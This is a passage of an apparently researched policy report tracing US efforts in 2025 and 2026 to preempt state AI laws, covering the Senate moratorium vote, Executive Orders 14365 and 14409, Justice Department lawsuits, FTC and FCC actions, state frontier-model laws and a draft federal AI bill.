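Cantwell made two good points about the amendment's wording in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. A law requiring companies to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot applies only to AI, so it is not generally applicable. A law limiting addictive recommendation algorithms necessarily burdens the systems that run them, so a social media company could argue in court that the burden was undue. More than 130 organisations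 objected on similar grounds, according to the committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. She told Axios (2025) that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium.

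The Senate adopted the amendment removing the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also opposed the wider bill, cast the only vote against it. The Senate then passed the bill without the moratorium, 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy.

Senators disliked the policy less than the 99-1 vote suggests. If every Democrat voted to strip the ban, only four Republicans were needed, and at least four had expressed reservations the week before. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters had little to gain by voting for a measure that was about to lose. Even Cruz voted to remove it, after blaming its failure on China, California's governor and "radical left-wing groups", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

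Tying the moratorium to broadband grants also seems to have hurt it. The link got the provision past the Byrd Rule, but Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected because it put the popular grants at risk. Rural states, many of them Republican, needed that money most.

Industry pressure clearly failed. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. The companies had either won over or already agreed with the White House and the Republican leadership, but they could not keep the support of the few senators they needed. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep trying.

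### The defence bill

In November, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes this bill, so members who dislike one provision face pressure to accept it for the sake of the rest. By then the industry was also preparing for the midterm elections through Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports light federal AI rules.

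Trump backed the attempt. Hawley, Greene and Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, spoke against it, according to a news report apparently reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). On November 26, Representative Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and other House members wrote to congressional leaders to oppose both a new moratorium and a recently leaked draft executive order on the same subject. Members of both parties agreed to leave preemption out of the final bill, according to WilmerHale's *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025).

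The draft order had leaked on November 19. The White House then appeared to pause it while Congress considered the defence bill, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) attributes the delay to opposition from many in Congress, including Republicans. When Congress did not act, Trump went ahead with the order.

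### The order of December 11

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), repeats the patchwork argument. It also argues that some state laws force developers to build "ideological bias" into models and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" from Congress and, until one exists, tells federal agencies to act against the "most onerous" state laws.

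The executive order could not cancel any state law. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) describes the order's instructions to officials as meant to make preemption easier later and to discourage states from regulating AI in the meantime.

Bullock also compared the signed order with the leaked draft. The draft criticised by name Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans. It mocked the idea of catastrophic risk from AI as "purely speculative" and blamed such laws on companies seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour them over competitors. The signed order kept only the criticism of Colorado's law. Bullock considered this a small win for people worried about catastrophic risks, but thought officials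 would probably still target SB 53.

#### Lawsuits by the Justice Department

The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. A state can keep enforcing its law unless a judge blocks it.

One suggested ground was that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred a limit, called the dormant commerce clause, that bars states from burdening such commerce too heavily even where Congress has passed no law. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the industry's most active investors, had argued in September 2025 that this limit invalidates some state AI laws, and Bullock presumes that the order refers to this argument. If so, the government adopted a legal theory that the firm had published three months earlier.

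The theory faces a difficult precedent in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that a state law generally passes the test unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses over outsiders, which the AI laws in question don't do. Supporters of the theory prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the court said that a neutral law can still fail if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for frontier developers, would do little to improve safety. Bullock replied that this is a policy judgement for New York's legislature, and that a federal court would be unlikely to overrule it.

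The other ground the order named was that existing federal regulations already preempt some state laws. This argument works only where a state law conflicts with a federal rule, and the administration had spent the year removing AI rules. A company with a strong preemption claim could also have sued without the department's help, but Bullock knew of no such suit against the best-known state AI laws.

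#### The Commerce Department's list

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. These had to include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The department could also praise state laws that promoted innovation.

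The list was meant to give the task force possible targets and to show agencies which states might lose funding. Listing a law does not change its validity.

#### Conditions on federal money

Bullock considered the funding provisions the part of the order most likely to affect state laws. They revived Cruz's idea of using BEAD as leverage. Many states had found ways to spend less than their full share on building networks, and in June the administration had withdrawn approval for other uses of the money. The unspent portion, known as "non-deployment" funds, came to an estimated $21 billion or more. The order directed the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

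Under Cruz's final version, a state could have avoided the condition by declining new money, but the order threatened funds from the existing program whether or not a state asked for more. The order also lacked the authority of a statute. Congress had set a formula for distributing BEAD money and had not told the department to use it to influence AI policy. The order tried to make up for this by asserting that fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects, an argument Bullock found hard to take seriously.

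A recent case favoured the states. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement, because the condition exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. But the BEAD statute gives the government extra protection by exempting these funding decisions from the usual law on agency procedure. In suits under the statute, courts can overturn the decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct, though states might persuade a court that this limit does not cover claims that the government lacked authority. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue soon after the draft leaked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026).

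The threat could work even if it is unlawful, because a state might wait years for its money while the courts decide. Two conservative commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, had pointed out during the June debate that California and New York could afford to give up BEAD funds and keep their laws, while smaller, rural, conservative states could not. The threat would therefore put the most pressure on states that mostly support the president.

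The order also required every agency to review its discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year. Agencies were to determine whether they could give grants on the condition that a state not pass a conflicting AI law, or that it promise not to enforce one while it received the grant. The conditions an agency can impose depend on the statute that authorizes each grant. The order set no deadline for the review.

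#### The two commissions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Communications Act lets the FCC preempt some state laws on telecommunications and information services, but *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) argues that, under existing precedent, AI systems fall into neither category. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called using the Act this way a "Quixotic exercise in futility".

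The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to models' truthful outputs. Such a statement explains how an agency interprets the law but is not legally binding. The IAPP notes that the statement could not create new preemption and that a binding FTC rule takes about seven years to make. According to Tech Policy Press, courts presume that federal law leaves state law in place unless Congress clearly intended otherwise, and the wording of the ban on deception is too general to show such intent.

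The order also has a factual problem in its claim that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The law requires developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination that is already unlawful, and Bullock could find nothing in it that requires a false answer. Bullock still thought it was a bad law because of its heavy paperwork. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed it, also thought it was a bad law and supported federal preemption partly to get rid of it. Legal experts quoted in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) said that a federal policy aimed at "truthful outputs" regulates the content of speech and could itself conflict with the First Amendment.

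#### The request for legislation

Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. This was the only route in the order that could produce broad preemption, but it required Congress to pass the law. The recommendation could not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety;
- data centres and computing infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permitting;
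- state governments' own purchase and use of AI;
- other topics to be decided later.

The leaked draft had no exception for child safety, and the addition of one suggests that the opposition in Congress and among family groups had a limited effect. The exceptions apply only to the proposed bill, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Sacks promised that the administration would not push back on child-safety laws, according to LAist, but the order itself contains no such commitment. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, called the order "a huge lost opportunity" for the administration to lead Republicans into a broad consultation on AI.

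## 2026: lawsuits, state laws and bills after the December order

Most of the December order's deadlines fell in the first three months of 2026, and agencies missed the important ones. The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on time, on January 9, according to S&P Global. Three more steps were due on March 11: the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws, its conditions on broadband funding, and the FTC's policy statement. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the agencies had not completed or announced any of them.

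### The Justice Department's cases

Colorado was the obvious first target. When Trump signed the order, Sacks called the state's law against algorithmic discrimination "probably the most excessive" but was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

The first lawsuit came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which asked a federal court in April 2026 to block the Colorado law before it took effect on June 30. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

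The Justice Department based its argument on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which limits how states may treat people differently by race or sex. The order had named two other grounds, interstate commerce and existing federal regulations. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the clause by making AI companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". This argument avoids the difficult Supreme Court precedent on interstate commerce, but it would be of little use against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which address catastrophic risks from frontier models, not discrimination.

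On April 27 a magistrate judge granted a joint request from xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general to pause the law, without deciding whether it was valid. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), Colorado could not investigate or punish violations that occurred before the court ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling. Once Colorado adopted rules under the law or a new law, xAI would have 28 days to file that request or an amended complaint (HR Dive, 2026).

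Colorado chose to replace its original law with SB 26-189, which the state House passed by 57 votes to 6 on May 9, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The new law sets disclosure duties and consumer rights for automated decisions from January 1, 2027. The lawsuit probably added urgency, but Governor Polis had disliked the original law since signing it, so federal pressure explains only part of the change.

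In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which uses AI to make fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without the government joining the case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). People can use such tools on photographs of children, so the filing seems to conflict with Sacks's promise that the administration would leave child-safety laws alone.

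The department formed another AI task force in November 2026, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The Commerce list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's delay left the FCC without a deadline for opening its proceeding on a national reporting standard, which was due 90 days after Commerce identified the state laws it considered onerous. Companies and states were also waiting to learn which laws the department would name. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and state laws on deepfakes, chatbots and automated hiring among the candidates. S&P Global reported that two members of Congress, Evans and Langworthy, asked the department to include the RAISE Act, saying it made New York a "de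 facto national regulator".

The threat to withhold the roughly $21 billion in unspent BEAD money remained just as vague. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a Senate committee in February that states would keep the money, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, but how the department would apply the order's AI condition was still unclear.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance in March, saying it needed more time to review comments. In September it let states spend some of the money on homes and businesses that the first round had missed. StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* explains that this did not settle whether states could use the rest for purposes such as job training or telehealth. The next day the agency said further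 guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that six senators from both parties pressed the agency for that guidance at the end of the month.

The September decision may weaken the threat. A research institute at New York Law School estimated that the extra building round could use $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave less to withhold. But the delay also helps the administration, because states have no definite condition to challenge in court, while their legislators still have to consider what an AI law might cost.

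In April, some Missouri lawmakers hesitated to advance an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

### Calls to Republican legislators

The White House also contacted state lawmakers directly, a step the order had not mentioned. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs and senior advisers helped lead the effort. A White House official described the contacts as routine coordination, but lawmakers in several states found them more coercive, partly because of the threat to federal funds. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had pressed Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to change their AI bills, and that some people familiar with the talks saw this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills.

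The White House opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, without proposing changes that would make it acceptable. The bill died in the state Senate. The Next Web (2026) notes that the bill covered only developers that used at least 10^26 operations to train a model and capped penalties at $1 million. Fiefia argued that Republicans should defend states' rights especially when their party holds the presidency, to show that the principle isn't partisan.

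These calls may have influenced state legislation more than the order's formal measures did. They needed no legal authority, and a state could not challenge them in court as it could a grant condition. But they worked best on legislators who wanted to stay on good terms with Trump, so they were unlikely to stop a bill in California, New York or Illinois.

### The FTC and the FCC

The FTC proposed its policy statement in July 2026, almost four months late. The commissioners approved it 2-0 and invited comments until July 31, according to the FTC (2026).

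In its proposal, the FTC argues that AI companies have led users to expect systems that try to answer accurately, so a company that secretly trains a model to serve an ideological goal instead deceives those users and breaks the federal ban on deceptive practices. A state law that requires such deception would conflict with the ban, so federal law would override it to that extent. The FTC's main example is Colorado's law, including the revised version, which it says could still make developers liable when their customers use AI in discriminatory ways. Ordinary factual errors, or "hallucinations", would not count as deception, although a company could be liable for misrepresenting how often they occur.

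The argument has a gap, because even under the proposal a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them clearly what its model aims to do. A company could therefore obey both governments by adjusting its model to comply with Colorado's law and disclosing the adjustment prominently. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests a possible reply, which is that state laws may still be an obstacle to the federal law's purpose if they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully.

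The law firm also expects companies to object that terms such as "objectivity" are too vague and that policing ideological bias violates the First Amendment. Businesses that customise another company's model could face investigation too, even for features they can't control. The policy might free companies from some state rules but would expose them to a new federal risk.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the commission would open its proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. Twenty-three attorneys general argued in comments to the commission that it has no power to preempt state AI laws, which they said have nothing to do with limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. In November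 2026 it still argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

### The recommendations to Congress and the Great American AI Act

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress the recommendations the order had requested for a preemption law. They were just four pages long and left Congress to work out the details. Axios described them as a list of priorities and said Republicans would struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into a bill that Democrats would also support.

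On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a much more detailed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte's office said they wanted comments before formally introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined as co-sponsors, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

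For three years, the draft would preempt state laws on how companies develop AI models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) and other reports. States could still regulate activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, according to draft text quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's AB 1008, according to a document from Trahan's office described in Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), which cites Roll Call.

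In return, federal law would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models' risks, report to the government and submit to outside audits. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and allow civil penalties for breaking its main requirements, according to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026).

This addressed the main objection to the 2025 moratorium, which was that it offered no federal standard in exchange. It also left states far more room to act. But the line between development and deployment could be difficult to apply. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish a safety plan before releasing a model, which looks like regulation of development, and to report accidents afterwards, which looks like regulation of deployment. A court might therefore have had to split the law.

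The draft soon drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. On June 9 Trahan said the sponsors were open to changes and hoped for action that year, as Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported. *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* (Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) had called the draft Republicans' last realistic chance to write federal AI rules before the midterm elections.

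Congress did not pass it before the elections. By December Trahan had a revised bill of her own, the FRONTIER Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), neither that bill nor the two other major frontier AI proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

### Three state laws on frontier models

States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to a count cited by S&P Global. They continued to enact AI laws after the December order. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

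The California, New York and Illinois laws share a basic design. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* (2026) notes that California's and New York's requirements overlap, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes Illinois's law as similar. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a yearly independent audit as the Illinois law's main addition.

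| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Incident reports and fines | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; fines up to $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
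| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | Report within 72 hours; fines up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Modelled on the other two | January 1, 2027 |

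The three laws mainly require a developer to publish its plan for handling severe risks and to tell the state when something goes badly wrong. None requires a state's permission to release a model. The leading companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the laws mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

Companies helped keep the California and New York laws modest. Both laws require transparency but avoid new legal liability and very large fines. OpenAI's lobbyists had "substantial input" into the laws, which largely match the company's preferences, according to *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, a May 2026 news report.

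Earlier versions of the bills were stricter. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits, but its sponsor removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill. New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After companies and investors lobbied against it, Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the fines to a tenth of those amounts and brought the text closer to California's. Much of the industry opposed the stricter New York bill, so OpenAI was probably not solely responsible for the changes.

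OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in May 2026, shortly before legislators were due to advance it. The final law included the kind of audit that California had dropped, so the states' rules are similar but not identical.

### Why OpenAI turned to the states

OpenAI's support for state laws was a change of direction. In March 2025 it had asked the federal government to consider relief from state rules for companies that voluntarily gave the government access to their models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz then helped lead the months of lobbying before the December order.

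Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI was promoting a strategy of getting large states to pass similar laws that together work as a national standard, which Congress might later adopt. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said it would be great to "wave a magic wand" and get a federal law, but that California, New York and Illinois were not waiting for Washington.

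Semafor, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, reported that month that the White House had given OpenAI a "green light" to pursue state regulation despite the December order. If the report is right, the administration was treating similar proposals very differently, because Fiefia's bill in Utah had also covered only frontier developers and capped penalties at $1 million. One possible explanation is that the White House had real influence over Republicans in Utah but very little over Democrats in Illinois, so it gave up little by letting OpenAI work in Illinois.

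A company that would prefer a single federal law still has reasons to want matching state laws. It can use one safety framework and one reporting system for all of them, with small adjustments. Supporting a bill early also gives it influence over the details, and legislators who have just passed a moderate law may be less interested in a stricter one. If Congress acts, it can copy a tested law that the company already follows. Matching state laws require little new work from OpenAI, which had its own safety framework before any state required one.

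The strategy also weakens the wider industry's case for federal preemption. If the largest states adopt nearly the same rules, and a leading developer helps write them, Congress has less of a patchwork to fix.

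## April to June 2026: the cancelled order on model review and the weaker one that replaced it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and decided not to release it to the public. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company feared hackers would use the model to attack critical infrastructure. Anthropic shared it with the US government and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, with a small group of technology companies and financial institutions whose software supports much of the internet.

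Those companies reportedly used Mythos to find thousands of flaws in widely used software, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm adds that AI models had found browser and operating system flaws that people had missed for decades, and had written working attacks for some flaws far faster than human experts could.

The administration found this harder to dismiss than earlier warnings. When Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025, most of the feared dangers lay in the future. Mythos already existed, and engineers could check the flaws it found. Anyone with a similar model could search for flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and federal agencies run, and attack before the owners installed a fix. Anthropic's caution gave only limited protection, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.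 Officials could also respond without abandoning their whole policy, since the Action Plan had listed cyberattacks among the risks the government should test for.

Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block their release. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

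Officials also disagreed in public. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews drugs before companies can sell them. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Agencies also competed for control, according to a Washington Post story that Kahn summarises. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading model tests through CAISI, but intelligence agencies wanted the job too. On May 5, Commerce announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber skills found in parts of the security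 agencies.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted a stricter system than the one officials were drafting. In the week of the planned signing, more than 60 of them, including the former adviser Steve Bannon, asked him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, then published a poll of Republican voters in which 79 percent favoured government safety tests before release and 87 percent wanted the government to have the power to block models that threatened national security. A poll from an advocacy group should be treated with some caution, but Trump clearly faced pressure from his own side for both stricter and looser rules.

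### The cancelled signing of May 21

By Wednesday, May 20, the order seemed settled. Officials had spent weeks negotiating its wording and briefed leading AI companies. The White House had invited technology executives to Trump's signing ceremony on Thursday afternoon. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated he would not oppose the voluntary framework.

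On Wednesday Trump gave a speech at the Coast Guard Academy and flew back to Washington. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that between that night and Thursday morning he spoke with Sacks, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Kahn, citing press accounts, places Sacks's call on Thursday. The sources do not give the exact times or order of the calls.

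On Thursday morning, with some executives already on their way to Washington, Trump told reporters in the Oval Office that he had postponed the signing. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he said. He said he did not want to do anything that might "get in the way" of the US lead over China, and that AI was creating large numbers of jobs. He also said of the order, "I really thought that could have been a blocker," according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

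In this account of the decision, only Trump's explanation comes from a named participant. The reports of the calls rely on unnamed sources, and some of the outlets may have spoken to the same people. Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to Axios' requests for comment.

Sacks told Trump that a voluntary review could work as a licensing system in practice and slow the release of new models, according to a Politico story that Kahn cites. He also feared that a later administration could easily make the review mandatory. The reports do not give Musk's and Zuckerberg's arguments.

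Semafor's unnamed sources said Musk and the others succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. Hassett, the council's director, had just publicly proposed a much stricter system, so if the sources are right, either the council's staff were divided or he had not been speaking for them.

The cancellation may have had other causes. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and called the order "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive term for people who fear an AI catastrophe. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the second remark to Sacks, but Axios does not. Some of Nextgov/FCW's sources said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

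Scheduling may have played a part, but it does not explain why Trump criticised the order itself. The calls probably affected his decision, because he had been ready to sign and changed his mind within hours of them. They may have swayed him so quickly because he already disliked regulation.

AI companies disagreed about the order. OpenAI supported it, according to one person who spoke to Semafor, and Kahn reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for voluntary vetting. Both companies were already restricting access to their most capable cyber models, so a government review would have changed their plans less than those of a company that wanted to release immediately. xAI had agreed to government testing two weeks earlier, so it is hard to read Musk's reported opposition as opposition to all testing.

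Some objections were about details. A technology industry source told Axios it was unclear why the Treasury would lead efforts to find and fix security flaws. NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) normally lead those. The source also asked whether a review of up to 90 days would stop a company from sharing its model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

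### What Order 14409 says

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, in private on June 2, twelve days after he cancelled the first ceremony. Much of the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns ordinary cyber defence. It directs agencies to protect their networks, hire more specialists and help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain AI security tools. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise crimes in which people use AI to break into computers.

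Section 3 of the order, on AI models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework for developers.

The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold at which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control, which Biden's order both covered. Developers could work out in advance whether Biden's reporting duty applied to them, because it used a published threshold for computing power, but under Trump's order they may have to ask the government.

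The NSA director makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The Commerce Department helps develop the test through NIST, but the order does not require the director to consult it on the decision. The order does not mention CAISI, although Davis Wright Tremaine expected the center's expertise to give it a meaningful role.

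The framework lets a developer do three things:

- Ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
- Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

The order's second item gives the government access to a model for 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The word "other" suggests that the government is also considered a trusted partner. Many reports misstate this item. Breaking Defense (2026) described access "for 30 days prior to publication", and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) called it 30 days of "pre-public access".

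A developer following the full process would give the model first to the government, which could use up to 30 days, then to the chosen partners and finally to the public. The order sets no length for the second stage, so the public might wait weeks or months longer than the partners. The order does not require a developer to accept any delay.

The order says early access should promote "secure innovation" and strengthen critical infrastructure. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners. Being chosen is a commercial advantage, because a bank or software company with early access can repair its systems, and perhaps build products, before its competitors see the model.

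Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This addresses the fear of an FDA for AI, but it limits only what officials can do under section 3. It does not stop an agency from using another law to restrict a model, and the order separately preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days later the administration used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

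A voluntary system can also put pressure on companies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that companies that stay out might be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to other developers' models. Davis Wright Tremaine raises the possibility of "soft mandates", in which officials use a review to obtain concessions. Because the test is classified, the government could widen or narrow its reach without telling the public.

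### What changed after the calls

The differences between the two texts are better evidence of what the opponents won than the accounts of the calls are. The table draws on Lennett, Axios and a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

| Subject | Draft prepared for May 21 | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
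| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing or preclearance | Disclaimed | Disclaimed |
| Standard for a covered frontier model | Set by the government | Set by the government |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developers and government together | Developers and government together |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST |
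| Treasury's role in finding and fixing flaws | Leading | Leading |

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the length of access the only substantive difference between the two orders. BGR reports that some industry officials had wanted to cut it to 14 days, so they got most of the reduction they sought. The shorter review partly addresses Sacks's complaint about slower releases, but not the complaint that a later president could make the system mandatory. The disclaimer of licensing was already in the draft he opposed. The Treasury also kept the role that Axios' industry source had questioned.

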